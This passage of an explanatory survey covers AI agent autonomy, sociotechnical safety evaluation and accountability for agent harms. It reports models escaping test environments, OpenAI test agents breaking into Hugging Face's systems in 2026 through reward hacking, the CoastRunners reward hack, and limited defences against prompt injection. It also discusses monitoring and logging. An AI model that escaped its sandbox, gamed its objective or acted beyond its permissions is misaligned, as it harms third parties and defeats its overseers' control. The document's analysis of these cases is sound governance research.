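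Her demand conflicts with the plan for agent advocates, in which Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar wanted regulators to stop platforms from blocking outside agents. They hoped such an agent could run a group chat across different messaging services. Signal has a strong reason to refuse, since one member's agent would expose the whole group. But a dominant shopping site could also cite privacy when it blocks an agent that compares prices. A regulator would have to treat the two cases differently, perhaps by letting apps shut agents out of private conversations but not out of public price lists.

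### Where to draw the line, and what refusal costs

Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy in two ways. In their table, an agent is fully autonomous if it creates and runs new code. In their introduction, it must be able to do so "beyond predefined constraints". By the first definition, ordinary coding agents were already fully autonomous. A ban on full autonomy would then give up much of what agents do best, because an agent limited to functions that people have already written cannot write one that is missing.

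Avoiding full autonomy under the second definition would mean giving up far less, because a coding agent could still work in a sealed environment with no route to the outside. But this works only if the environment is secure. Models have broken out of test environments that developers believed were secure, so a developer may learn that an agent was fully autonomous only after it has escaped. People also decide how secure to make the environment, and Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* blamed the Hugging Face incident of 2026 on a chain of poor human decisions.

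Either line would be hard to enforce against developers. The paper's example of a fully autonomous agent has two commands, one to create code and one to execute it. Anyone with a capable open model can add them, and Hugging Face counted 1.57 million repositories of generative models in November 2024. An inspector would also need to know what each agent can do, but the *2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers 30 leading agents, found documentation inconsistent across the field. Controlling access is more practical, since a bank or an operating system can refuse an agent's request regardless of who built the agent.

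Mitchell and colleagues say they find "no clear benefit" of fully autonomous agents, but their appendix lists some benefits, including complete automation of complex processes and possible breakthroughs on environmental problems. They may mean that no benefit is large enough to justify the risk, which is a defensible judgement about an agent with unlimited access. They respond to people who want full autonomy to understand human intelligence or to reach artificial general intelligence, but don't discuss what a careful company should do if its rivals build such agents anyway.

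Mitchell has also made a less absolute version of this objection. In the Institute for Security and Technology's podcast episode *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, she said that developers were deploying agents without corresponding advances in security and privacy, and that innovation should focus on those areas first. This suggests that she wants those advances to come before deployment, more than she wants a permanent ban. Khlaaf, Deborah Raji, Kapoor and a Hugging Face colleague of Mitchell's had already helped to write a research agenda along these lines, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025). It called for rigorous safeguards for agents and acknowledged that defences against prompt injection were limited. Someone can support that research and still refuse to put an agent in a power station until the research succeeds.

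### Limits on autonomy in AI safety

Researchers who fear losing control of AI also want limits on autonomy, and their reasons overlap with those of ethics scholars. Mitchell and colleagues compare their concern about safety to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment from AI safety in which a machine told to make paperclips causes catastrophe by pursuing that goal without limit. They end with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on the way and people discovered the error by comparing warning systems.

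But they draw the line in a different place. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reserves the term "fully autonomous" for AI that develops its own objectives, and argues partly from the prospect of superintelligence. The shop's agent has no objective of its own when it writes a payment program. Mitchell and colleagues still consider it too dangerous, because it does what the shop wants by a method nobody approved.

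AI companies' safety rules are often based on what a model is able to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* reports that Anthropic's policy for handling more capable models associates even "low-level autonomous capabilities" with "significantly higher risk". The Hugging Face scale is based instead on what the surrounding program permits. It therefore puts a weak model at the top if the model may run any code it writes, though it might achieve little. A brilliant model that only drafts emails is at the bottom, even if it could manipulate the employee who reads them. Developers need to consider both capability and permissions, because the worst case is a capable model with wide permissions.

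In November 2026 Khlaaf told WIRED, according to the AI Now Institute's *Press Archives*, that real safety concerns differ from unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and she pointed to the established standards and methods of risk assessment. Whittaker's objection is partly about power. In the talk *AI Agent, AI Spy*, she and Udbhav Tiwari described agents turning operating systems from fairly neutral managers of a device's resources into infrastructure that pursues goals under its maker's control. Even if an agent always obeyed its maker, so that no one feared losing control of it, Whittaker would still want it kept out of her users' messages.

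## Sociotechnical approaches to AI safety

Some AI ethics scholars disputed the meaning of "safety" and adopted the term for their own programme. They argued that nobody can tell whether a model is safe without knowing who uses it, for what purpose and under whose supervision.

### What crash investigators found

The technical safety agenda that AI ethics scholars were arguing with took much of its vocabulary from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. The paper treats safety as the prevention of accidents, in which a system designed for a particular task does something harmful and unexpected. It sorts accidents by where in the technical design something went wrong.

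Deborah Raji, who also led the 2022 study of broken AI products, and Roel Dobbe, an engineer now at Delft University of Technology, applied this vocabulary to real failures. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), they matched three of the problems to real cases and examined what had gone wrong. The paper cites nothing later than 2020, so its cases predate the chatbots.

One of the problems is safe exploration, which means letting a system learn without hurting anyone. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber already had a backup for inattentive operators. Managers could review how operators behaved on the road, but they rarely did. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

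In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car's software could not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The system had what safety researchers call safe interruptibility, meaning the driver could have overridden it at any moment. But he had come to rely on it and did not intervene in time.

Better software would have prevented both the Uber and Tesla crashes. But the cars were effectively products in public testing, and occasional failures were expected. According to Raji and Dobbe, the safety measures worked technically but people did not use them. This fits the Uber crash better than the Tesla crash, because investigators also criticised how the Tesla monitored its driver's attention, which is a design fault.

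The second problem, avoiding side effects, covers harm that nobody intended or foresaw. Raji and Dobbe replied that companies sometimes know about a harm and accept it because other people bear it. Netflix exposed customers' viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations, and customers sued. US law protects video records unusually well, and Raji and Dobbe doubted that Netflix would have backed down without that protection. A better objective for the algorithm would not have helped, since the company wanted the accuracy that the records made possible.

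Their third case concerns oversight of systems whose results are too costly to check often. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson that was meant to recommend treatments. Privacy law prevented the developers from using patient records, so they used medical guidelines and published studies instead. Then US regulators approved a very effective new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The programme closed before any doctor trusted it with real patients. IBM's genomics product did better because genetic data are structured and consistently recorded. The useful decision in this case was which task to attempt, and someone had to make it before considering how to supervise the model.

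Raji and Dobbe concluded that investigators hardly ever attribute such failures to a technical malfunction. A handful of chosen cases cannot support that generalization, but they do show that a list of technical design errors omits problems such as a manager who never looks at the recordings or a company that knowingly sacrifices its customers' privacy for accuracy.

### Lazar and Nelson's argument, and a theorem about exclusion

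In July 2023 Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, took the argument to policymakers in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*. AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce and was planning a summit. Companies and governments were therefore basing their research priorities on a technical agenda that Lazar and Nelson considered unable to answer the critical questions. They concluded that "only a sociotechnical approach" could limit present or future dangers.

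That November Lazar explained why at a Stanford workshop for researchers from both fields, which Valenzuela and Harding (2024) described in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*. He treated safety as a normative goal, meaning that someone has to decide what should count as safe. He argued that setting such a goal well requires deep technical work and an equally good understanding of how technology interacts with incentives and power. This claim is more careful than the article's, which used the word "only". An engineer can protect people by patching a security hole without having studied power relations, but technical skill isn't enough to decide which risks a company may impose on them.

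Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, gave the workshop an argument for wider participation based on mathematical work in AI safety. He and Simon Zhuang had studied what happens when a system optimises a score that omits some of what its user cares about. Suppose a video service can divide 100 units of effort between entertaining viewers, checking the news and protecting children, but its score measures only the first two. Moving effort away from protecting children raises the score, so the system eventually moves all of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, such optimisation ends in states that are arbitrarily bad for the user.

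Hadfield-Menell then replaced the single user with a group of people who each care about something different. The same proof implies that anyone whose concern is left out of the score ends up worse off than before, rather than just missing the benefits. Audience members pointed out that the proof assumes the concerns are independent. If parents cancel their subscriptions when children see violent videos, protecting children can still help the system's score even though the score doesn't include them. The argument is strongest for groups whose treatment does not affect revenue, because they lack this protection.

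### Three layers of evaluation

The most detailed version of the programme came from Google DeepMind. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, borrowed their reasoning from system safety, a branch of engineering. Engineers who handled hazardous materials in tightly controlled settings used to examine how each part could fail, and treated the sum of these checks as a check of the whole. This works badly where people and software interact freely, since harm can come from the interaction even when every part does its job. Weidinger and colleagues thought that tests of AI models were repeating the mistake. They proposed three layers of evaluation, each taking in more of the context:

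| Layer | What evaluators study | Typical methods | Who is best placed to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model's outputs, training data and filters | Benchmarks, human ratings, attempts to provoke bad outputs | The model's developer |
| Human interaction | What happens to people who use the system | Experiments, user research, monitoring of actual use | The developer of the application |
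| Systemic impact | Effects on institutions, the economy and the environment | Pilot projects, impact assessments, forecasts | Governments and other outside bodies |

The layers do not have to be studied in sequence. Economists can study the effects of a comparable technology before a model exists, and developers can keep testing the model's capabilities after its release.

Weidinger and colleagues applied all three layers to misinformation. At the capability layer, evaluators can check a model's statements against Wikipedia, but falsehood alone is a poor guide to harm, since a video of a cat scuba diving is false but misleads nobody. Evaluators therefore also need to measure how realistic an output looks and whether it concerns a sensitive subject, such as police violence just before an election.

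Evaluations at the human interaction layer test whether people are deceived. Context can reverse a capability test's ranking. Suppose one chatbot gives false answers to 2% of health questions and its users believe 80% of those answers. Another gives false answers to 5%, but it displays its sources so clearly that users believe only 10% of its false answers. A capability test would rank the first chatbot as safer, even though it misleads users on 16 questions in every thousand and the second on only five.

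Experiments can also reveal harm from a safety measure. When a platform labels some posts as fake, readers may become more likely to believe unlabeled posts. Testing the model would not reveal this effect, because the label is not part of the model.

At the systemic layer, researchers ask whether the public loses trust in the media, or whether AI-generated material displaces human knowledge. One study compared places with different access to a generative AI system by their activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. In May 2023 an AI-generated picture led several news outlets to falsely report an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market briefly fell. The picture's realism belongs to the capability layer and the editors' mistake to the human interaction layer. The fall in the market also depended on how quickly outlets repeat one another and traders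 react.

Weidinger and colleagues collected every safety evaluation of generative AI they could find up to 10 October 2023. According to *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), 85.6% of these evaluations tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Three quarters tested only text, while four evaluations covered audio and none covered video.

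Even the popular subjects had large gaps. The survey found 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotypes, but 60 of them covered only text, and 17% measured whether a model associates occupations with men or women. Other forms of bias, such as bias against disabled or old people, received much less attention. This is partly because researchers reuse each other's tests. Two benchmarks designed to check whether a program can identify which person a pronoun refers to became standard tests of bias, and later inspired tests of image generators. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to 15 December 2023, covering more than 200 evaluations, and found the same gaps.

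These counts don't measure quality, and one good field study may be worth more than twenty benchmarks. The survey also excluded methods that nobody had yet applied to generative AI, which was too new for many long-term studies, so some of the imbalance reflected the age of the subject. By 2026 there were more experiments on how people come to depend on chatbots, but Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues still found in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) that research with human subjects was rare.

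The proposed division of labour deserves some suspicion, since it comes from a company's employees and leaves the broadest harms mainly to outsiders. Weidinger and colleagues also said that all parties share responsibility for every layer, and that application developers hold usage data that would help measure systemic effects. Google builds both models and applications, so by this reasoning it has the main responsibility for two layers and holds much of the evidence for the third.

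### How the framing spread

Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society reported after the workshop that Lazar and other participants were planning more events to develop a "subfield of sociotechnical AI safety". Data & Society, which had supported the *Stochastic Parrots* authors against the pause letter, published a reading list, *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, with Lazar and Nelson's article at the top. Curtis and colleagues' *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledged that differing priorities had led to conflict between the camps, but found that both wanted many of the same outcomes. In research on language processing, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) adopted the three layers to discuss why people label the same text differently.

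In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers published by 1 November 2023 to see whether safety research was really about human extinction. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Kasirzadeh argued that equating safety with preventing extinction sidelines engineers who are fixing today's brittle systems, and may make lawmakers dismiss the subject as science fiction. She wanted to keep considering unlikely catastrophes but give priority to risks that people can already measure.

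Their choice of papers probably favours this conclusion. As Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh noted in their later study, the newest safety research often appears in preprints and blog posts, so a review limited to peer-reviewed work misses much of it. The review can show that a large body of ordinary safety engineering exists, but not how much of the field it makes up.

In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought more than 45 experts to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening, including people from institutes critical of the AI industry, such as AI Now, and from companies such as Meta, Mistral and Google DeepMind. François and colleagues reported growing recognition that safety is at least as much a property of the system as of the model, citing an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that made this point. In their example, doctors use speech recognition software to transcribe consultations,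 and it sometimes invents medical treatments. The same kind of error would do far less damage in the subtitles of a comedy.

François and colleagues set five priorities: participation by affected people, content filters that can keep up with new models, shared safety infrastructure, rigorous safeguards for agents, and a broader list of harms. Agents show why the system around a model matters, because the damage from prompt injection depends on what the agent has permission to do. François and colleagues also warned that agents had limited defences against compositional attacks, which can combine steps that each look harmless.

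Many participants had an interest in concluding that safety depends mostly on the system around a model, because that gives less reason to restrict open models. Mozilla favours such models, and several of the companies publish them. The argument works for a hospital that wants to use an open model responsibly. It is weaker for deliberate misuse, which François and colleagues recognised as a separate category, because a criminal can download the same model and build a system without filters or other safeguards.

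The annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI attracts many technical safety researchers, whereas FAccT and AIES focus on ethics. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly from the 2026 conference. Experts from every background agreed that studies of people produce valuable evidence, but technical researchers valued these studies less and collaborated less across disciplines. Many respondents lacked time, money or access to participants. People who attend this conference are probably more open to other disciplines than most researchers, so the divide may be wider elsewhere.

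### Objections from both sides

Some ethics scholars thought their colleagues conceded too much by adopting the language of safety. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as to humanity. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Brian Chen (2023), Data & Society's policy director, objected that the speech still anchored policymaking to "safe AI". A government that starts from safety tends to ask how to make a system acceptable, and may never ask whether anyone should build it. For example, a welfare agency could test its fraud software thoroughly with real claimants and still use it to drive people off benefits they need.

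Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a related danger, "superficial co-optation", in which one side borrows the other's concerns as cover without changing its own methods or priorities. Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at UCLA, told the Stanford workshop that AI safety already had its own forums, career advice, prizes and source texts, with close ties to the effective altruism movement. Scholars who adopt the word "safety" may therefore have to seek money and recognition from people who still define it more narrowly.

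Defenders of the word "safety" can reply that safety engineering is much older than AI safety. The investigators who blamed Uber's safety culture did not rely on a theory of superintelligence. If ethics scholars abandoned the term, other people would still write it into law. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* pointed out that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as a safety matter, and contrasted this with SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful models. The definition that prevails affects who gets protection. Still, Chen's worry has some support. In 2025, two years after the article in Science, Dobbe published *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report.

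Engineers complain that the word "safety" now covers too much. Rauh and colleagues define it as "the absence or successful mitigation of danger or harm", which includes both a data centre that depletes a town's water supply and a model that helps someone make a weapon. A team with a month left before release cannot work on every such problem, and the definition gives it no basis for deciding which to address first.

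*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends the broad definition and recommends judging every effort to prevent harm on its merits, without arbitrary distinctions between kinds of harm. This is a good reason not to exclude bias or privacy in advance, but the team still has to compare them with other harms. Weidinger and colleagues say decisions about what is safe enough should come from legitimate processes, such as expert groups, democratic institutions or deliberation that includes affected people. Participants at Stanford, however, worried that long consultations could delay justice.

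A broad definition of safety becomes manageable once people apply it to a particular product. Aviation safety covers both cracked metal and tired pilots, but engineers still make decisions because they are considering one aircraft and one airline. A broad definition is harder to manage for a general-purpose model, because its developer does not know what people will do with it.

### What a developer would do differently

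Shalaleh Rismani, a researcher at the Mila institute in Quebec, recommended a method from safety engineering called System Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and work back to the decisions that could cause them. Suppose a hospital buys an agent that reorders medicines. A capability test might give it a thousand questions about stock levels and count the correct answers. Rismani's method would produce something more like this:

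| Step | What the analysts might write for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Name the losses | A patient goes without a drug, or the hospital pays for stock it cannot use |
| Map who controls what | The agent sends orders, a pharmacist can change them and the supplier confirms delivery |
| Identify unsafe actions | The agent orders too late, or cancels an order that a ward still needs |
| Explain how they could happen | The supplier changes its delivery codes, and the pharmacist has stopped checking because the agent is usually right |

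A test of the model would never reveal the pharmacist's habit. Once analysts have recorded it, the developer can respond, for instance by requiring a weekly count of the shelves. The hospital can also check, as Uber's managers did not, whether people use their power to intervene. It could try the agent on one ward first and watch what happens.

Weidinger and colleagues add that the developer should keep the people who evaluate a system separate from those who build it, and give the results to someone who can delay or withdraw the product. The developer should also monitor the system after release and give people a quick way to seek redress, since no evaluation finds every problem.

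Developers can also let outsiders help write the principles a model is trained on. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. According to Valenzuela and Harding, the model trained on the public's principles performed as well as one trained on the company's, and showed slightly less bias on one benchmark. But the public list included only principles that enough participants agreed on, so it could leave out what matters most to a minority. The sample also doesn't represent users in other countries.

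Rismani's method also has limits, because analysts need some control over the system and must already know which losses they care about. Both are difficult with a chatbot that accepts any question, and more so with an agent that can take on almost any task. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that developers of general-purpose models imagine likely uses, test the riskiest ones first and then monitor how people use the models. The hospital can analyse its own pharmacy much better than the developer can, but it needs to know how the model was tested and where it tends to fail, which usually only the developer knows.

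## Who answers for harm when an agent acts

Usually one organisation trains the model behind an AI agent, another builds a product on it, and a third deploys that product. When the agent harms someone, each can blame the others. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that the ordinary method of finding fault then fails. That method is to identify an actor, show that the actor had a duty, and connect a breach of that duty to an injury. It assumes that the actors are human, that they make decisions in sequence, and that outsiders can trace the causes. The paper argues that agents violate all three assumptions at once. Other scholars think existing principles already determine who is responsible, and that agents mainly make responsibility harder to prove.

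### A warning from 2023

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, took up the subject at FAccT when there were few agents to study. They didn't try to draw a line between agents and other programs. Instead they named four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
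- **Directness of impact:** it affects the world with no person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if its makers had designed it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on one another over time, or it makes predictions far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic, so the user no longer decides which papers matter. They called a factory robot autonomous because it can run for weeks without an operator, but they didn't call it an agent because it does only what its engineers specified.

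Some of the harms they foresaw would build up slowly from decisions that each look trivial. They cited evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm had contributed to higher rents across the United States. They also feared that people would lose collective control. Companies and governments might keep handing functions to agents, each time for a good reason, until nobody could explain how important decisions were made. Or power might become concentrated in the few firms that can afford to train the largest models.

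Other harms would come from behaviour that nobody designed. A program that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners left the course and went round in circles instead of finishing the race, because that earned more points. Researchers call this reward hacking. Chan and colleagues warned that it could do great damage in finance, health care or law.

Many ethics researchers disliked the word "agency" because it seemed to excuse companies from responsibility. Chan and colleagues shared the worry and insisted that a system's agency does not shift moral responsibility away from people. But they rejected the claim that designers control everything their systems do. They argued that people who rule out machine agency in advance will not notice when they are giving up their own. They compared a company that uses an agent to an employer, who can be liable for negligent hiring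 when an employee causes harm. The comparison works well because employees make their own decisions, yet an employer still answers for choosing them, giving them the job and failing to supervise them.

They suggested preventing harm through simulated trials before release, a regulator that would approve algorithms as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, and a ban on highly agentic systems in fields such as criminal justice.

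### Many hands and the nearest human

It was hard to find someone to blame for harm long before agents existed. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that depends on computers. The best known is the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a system, the most visible cause of an accident may be far removed from the decision that mattered.

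Nissenbaum returned to the subject with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. They found that machine learning worsens the problem of many hands, since a company may adapt a model that others trained, using data that somebody else collected. Bias can enter with the data and grow at every later stage. The other barriers to accountability that she had identified also remained. Programmers dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and companies own software while disclaiming liability for it. The excuse about bugs is now more plausible because developers can cite statistics. If a program that looks for skin cancer is right 94% of the time, its developer can describe any missed tumour as one of the expected 6%.

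Cooper and colleagues called tracing such harms "an addressable technical challenge". They also drew on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who treats accountability as a relation between an actor that must explain itself and a forum that can question and penalize it. A society can choose an actor that did not directly cause the harm, perhaps because it can afford to pay or is best placed to explain. This makes the problem of many hands a smaller obstacle than it first appears. For example, someone made ill by a tin of soup can seek redress without finding the worker who sealed it badly.

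Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who is blamed when an automated system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system's reputation.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that measured this water directly, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble from a clogged pipe. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the attention they received hid the role of the people who designed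 the control room, ran the plant and failed to regulate it. She applies the same idea to the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard, and to the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash in Arizona, who faced a possible manslaughter charge.

When an agent acts, the person most directly involved is often whoever clicked "approve". The click records that a person agreed, even if it prevents few mistakes.

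### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Traceability means being able to establish afterwards which system did what, on whose instruction and under whose responsibility. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) considered three ways to provide it.

An identifier shows other people that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. It could accompany each request the agent sends to a website and link to a card that lists the underlying model, the agent's permissions, earlier incidents, and the people and companies responsible. A bank could turn away an agent whose card showed poor security. The second measure is real-time monitoring, in which software checks the agent's actions and can pause a large payment until the user confirms it. The third is a log of what the agent received and did, which investigators can read later. The company that runs the agent can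 log everything, while a website the agent visits can log only its own interactions with the agent.

Others soon took up these ideas. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) asked governments to support identifiers that show which developer is accountable. Alan Chan and several colleagues developed the ideas further in *IDs for AI Systems*, and Seth Lazar joined some of them to write *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can make an agent record its own activity automatically and in detail, which is an advantage over human workers. But agents work too fast and at too large a scale for ordinary monitoring, and a full record of an agent's actions may still not show why it took them.

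Traceability reduces privacy, because the log of an agent that handles somebody's email, shopping and medical appointments records much of that person's private life. Chan and colleagues warned that governments or companies could use such logs to surveil people more easily than they could watch them directly, because so much activity passes through the company that runs the agent. They proposed collecting more detail where the risk is higher. Most parties would see only combined statistics, and an independent adjudicator could decide who may see records that identify a person.

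This leaves two gaps. Harm that builds up slowly may come from agents that looked harmless, so nobody will have kept detailed records of them. People who want to hide can also run an open model on their own hardware, with no company involved to attach an identifier. A cloud provider might notice thousands of such agents but would be unlikely to notice just one.

### What developers disclose

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) compiled the first public database of agents in use, *The AI Agent Index*. They found that developers published plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety. The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 products that were available at the end of 2025: 12 chat assistants, 5 agents that operate a web browser and 13 platforms that automate work for businesses. All are widely used or come from important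 companies, and none does only one kind of job. Seven researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each product.

| What they looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Information on safety, testing and social impact | Nothing public for 135 of 240 entries |
| Telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI | No documented practice for 21 of the 30 agents |
| Stable technical details by which websites can recognise the agent | Published for 7 agents, while 6 imitate an ordinary person's browser |
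| A cryptographic signature on the agent's requests, which websites can check | One agent, ChatGPT Agent |
| A detailed record of actions that the user can see | 10 agents |
| Results of the company's own safety tests | None public for 25 agents |

A company with an empty entry may still be doing safety work, because the index relies on public documents and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. Products have also changed since 2025. But an injured person has to start from public documents too. Business platforms had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries missing, and they generally leave customers to tell people that an AI is involved. The seller cannot foresee every use and the buyer cannot inspect the model, so Staufer and colleagues describe "accountability diffusion", in which no single organisation is clearly responsible.

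### A wrongly cancelled benefit

Suppose a welfare office uses one of these platforms to review disability payments. The agent looks up each claimant's earnings in a private company's wage database, recommends cancelling the payments of anyone above the limit, and writes the letter. It recommends this for a woman who has not worked for two years. A caseworker approves the recommendation in a batch of 200, which takes her 20 minutes. Each party knows something different:

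| Party | What it can know | What it probably cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant | Her own earnings, and whatever the letter tells her | That an agent was involved, unless the letter mentions it |
| The caseworker | The agent's summary and recommendation | The wage record behind them, unless her screen shows it |
| The welfare office | Its instructions to the agent, and how many cases it expects a caseworker to approve | How well the model handles unusual wage records |
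| The platform company | What the agent received and did at each step, if it keeps logs | Whether the claimant really worked |
| The model's developer | How the model performed in tests, and the text it processed, if the developer keeps it | The rules of the benefit, and what happened to the claimant |
| The wage database | The question it received and the record it returned | What the agent made of the record |

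The most useful record is the platform's log of the agent's recommendation, if it includes the office's instruction, the wage record and the agent's output. If the log shows that the database returned the wages of another woman with the same name, the data company made the first mistake, though perhaps the office should have required a second identity check. If the record was correct and the agent misread it, investigators will want to know whether the platform company had tested the agent for this job. If the office had typed in the wrong income limit, the agent followed a mistaken instruction.

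The office also needs the times of the approvals. The caseworker spent an average of six seconds on each case, which is too short to check anything. She approved the decision at a pace the office set, so a manager who disciplined her would be treating her as what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure she had little control over.

All this depends on somebody keeping the log. When Chan and colleagues wrote, Google offered some customers a service without logging, though it still kept records for 72 hours for practical reasons. Under those terms, the evidence would probably be gone before the letter arrived. The office would have to make sure the logs are kept for at least as long as the claimant can appeal.

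But she should not have to wait for any of this, because she had a right to the money and the office stopped it. The office can restore her payments as soon as she shows that she has no earnings, then use the log to settle with its suppliers who should bear the cost. Accountability fails her if the office blames the software and her appeal takes two years. Michigan's fraud program showed that this can happen without an agent.

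### Reading the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Headlines called the agents rogue. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, disagreed, saying "It was asked to do something, and it did it" in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He thought the agent had found a way to cheat, which is what the 2023 paper meant by reward hacking. OpenAI at first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", according to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

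Accountability researchers objected to both "rogue" and "misaligned". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argued that an investigator who starts with the model's behaviour helps the company defend itself, because the incident then looks novel and unforeseeable. They would start with what managers knew and decided. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs and let the tests continue. In a report for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, they call such cases "AI model hazards", meaning conventional safeguard failures that a company can be held responsible for.

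In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (2026), Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, the institute where Elish wrote about crumple zones, says that a company gives an agent "delegated discretion", the freedom to choose how to do a task. The company must therefore keep the agent within limits, even if it cannot predict the particular step. In this case, several teams had each seen part of the trouble as a different kind of problem, and nobody had put the parts together. This is the problem of many hands inside one company, where it is a poor excuse because the company decides who receives a warning and who can stop a test. Singh wants OpenAI to record its evidence and reasons whenever it restarts work after a failure. Logs of agents' actions would not contain this record, which is probably the most important one for the break-in.

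The computer scientist Tom Dietterich made the best case for the word "rogue" in a discussion that AIhub (2026) published. Without claiming that the agents had rebelled, he said they were rogue "in some sense", because software can keep running after people have lost the means to stop it, as old computer viruses do. He also blamed OpenAI's monitoring and organisation, and wanted every agent to have a cryptographic identity so that people could find it and shut it down. Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen compared the company to someone who brings an untrainable dog to a playground on a weak leash and then offers the dog's wildness as an excuse. Her comparison is compatible with Dietterich's point, because the harder an agent is to control, the more reason a company has not to deploy it.

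Other writers argued that humans remain responsible because agents lack capacities that responsibility requires. In *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, Fernández-Macías (2026) defined agency as the ability to originate one's own goals. He thought the incident showed that the agents lacked this ability, since they kept pursuing impossible tasks that a being with its own goals would have questioned. He concluded that responsibility lies with whoever sets the goals and the conditions. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, with Nobel Suhendra, 2026) argued that a language model extends a story from within and cannot step back to ask whether the story makes sense, so it cannot take responsibility for a plan.

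These reasons not to blame the model are a risky basis for blaming the company, because somebody may one day build an agent that forms its own goals. Its maker would still have built it and put it to work. The comparison with employers does not depend on whether agents form their own goals, since employees have goals of their own too.

Nguyen and colleagues also go too far when they say there is no evidence that OpenAI's agents could not be controlled. The ignored warnings suggest that people could have stopped these tests sooner, but they reveal little about whether a more capable agent would stay within its limits. Investigators also have to study how models behave, because the precautions a company should have taken depend on what it could expect its model to do.

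A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries without needing a new theory of machine responsibility. In late November, Slavkovik said many academics were asking why nobody had been punished yet.

### Where existing rules run out

Medsker and Virmani agree with critics of the word "rogue" about who is responsible. They call it a category mistake to treat an agent's ability to run unattended as moral autonomy, because this hides the people who set its permissions. They doubt that institutions can hold those people accountable, because causes are spread over many actors, agents act faster than anyone can intervene, and the law has gaps.

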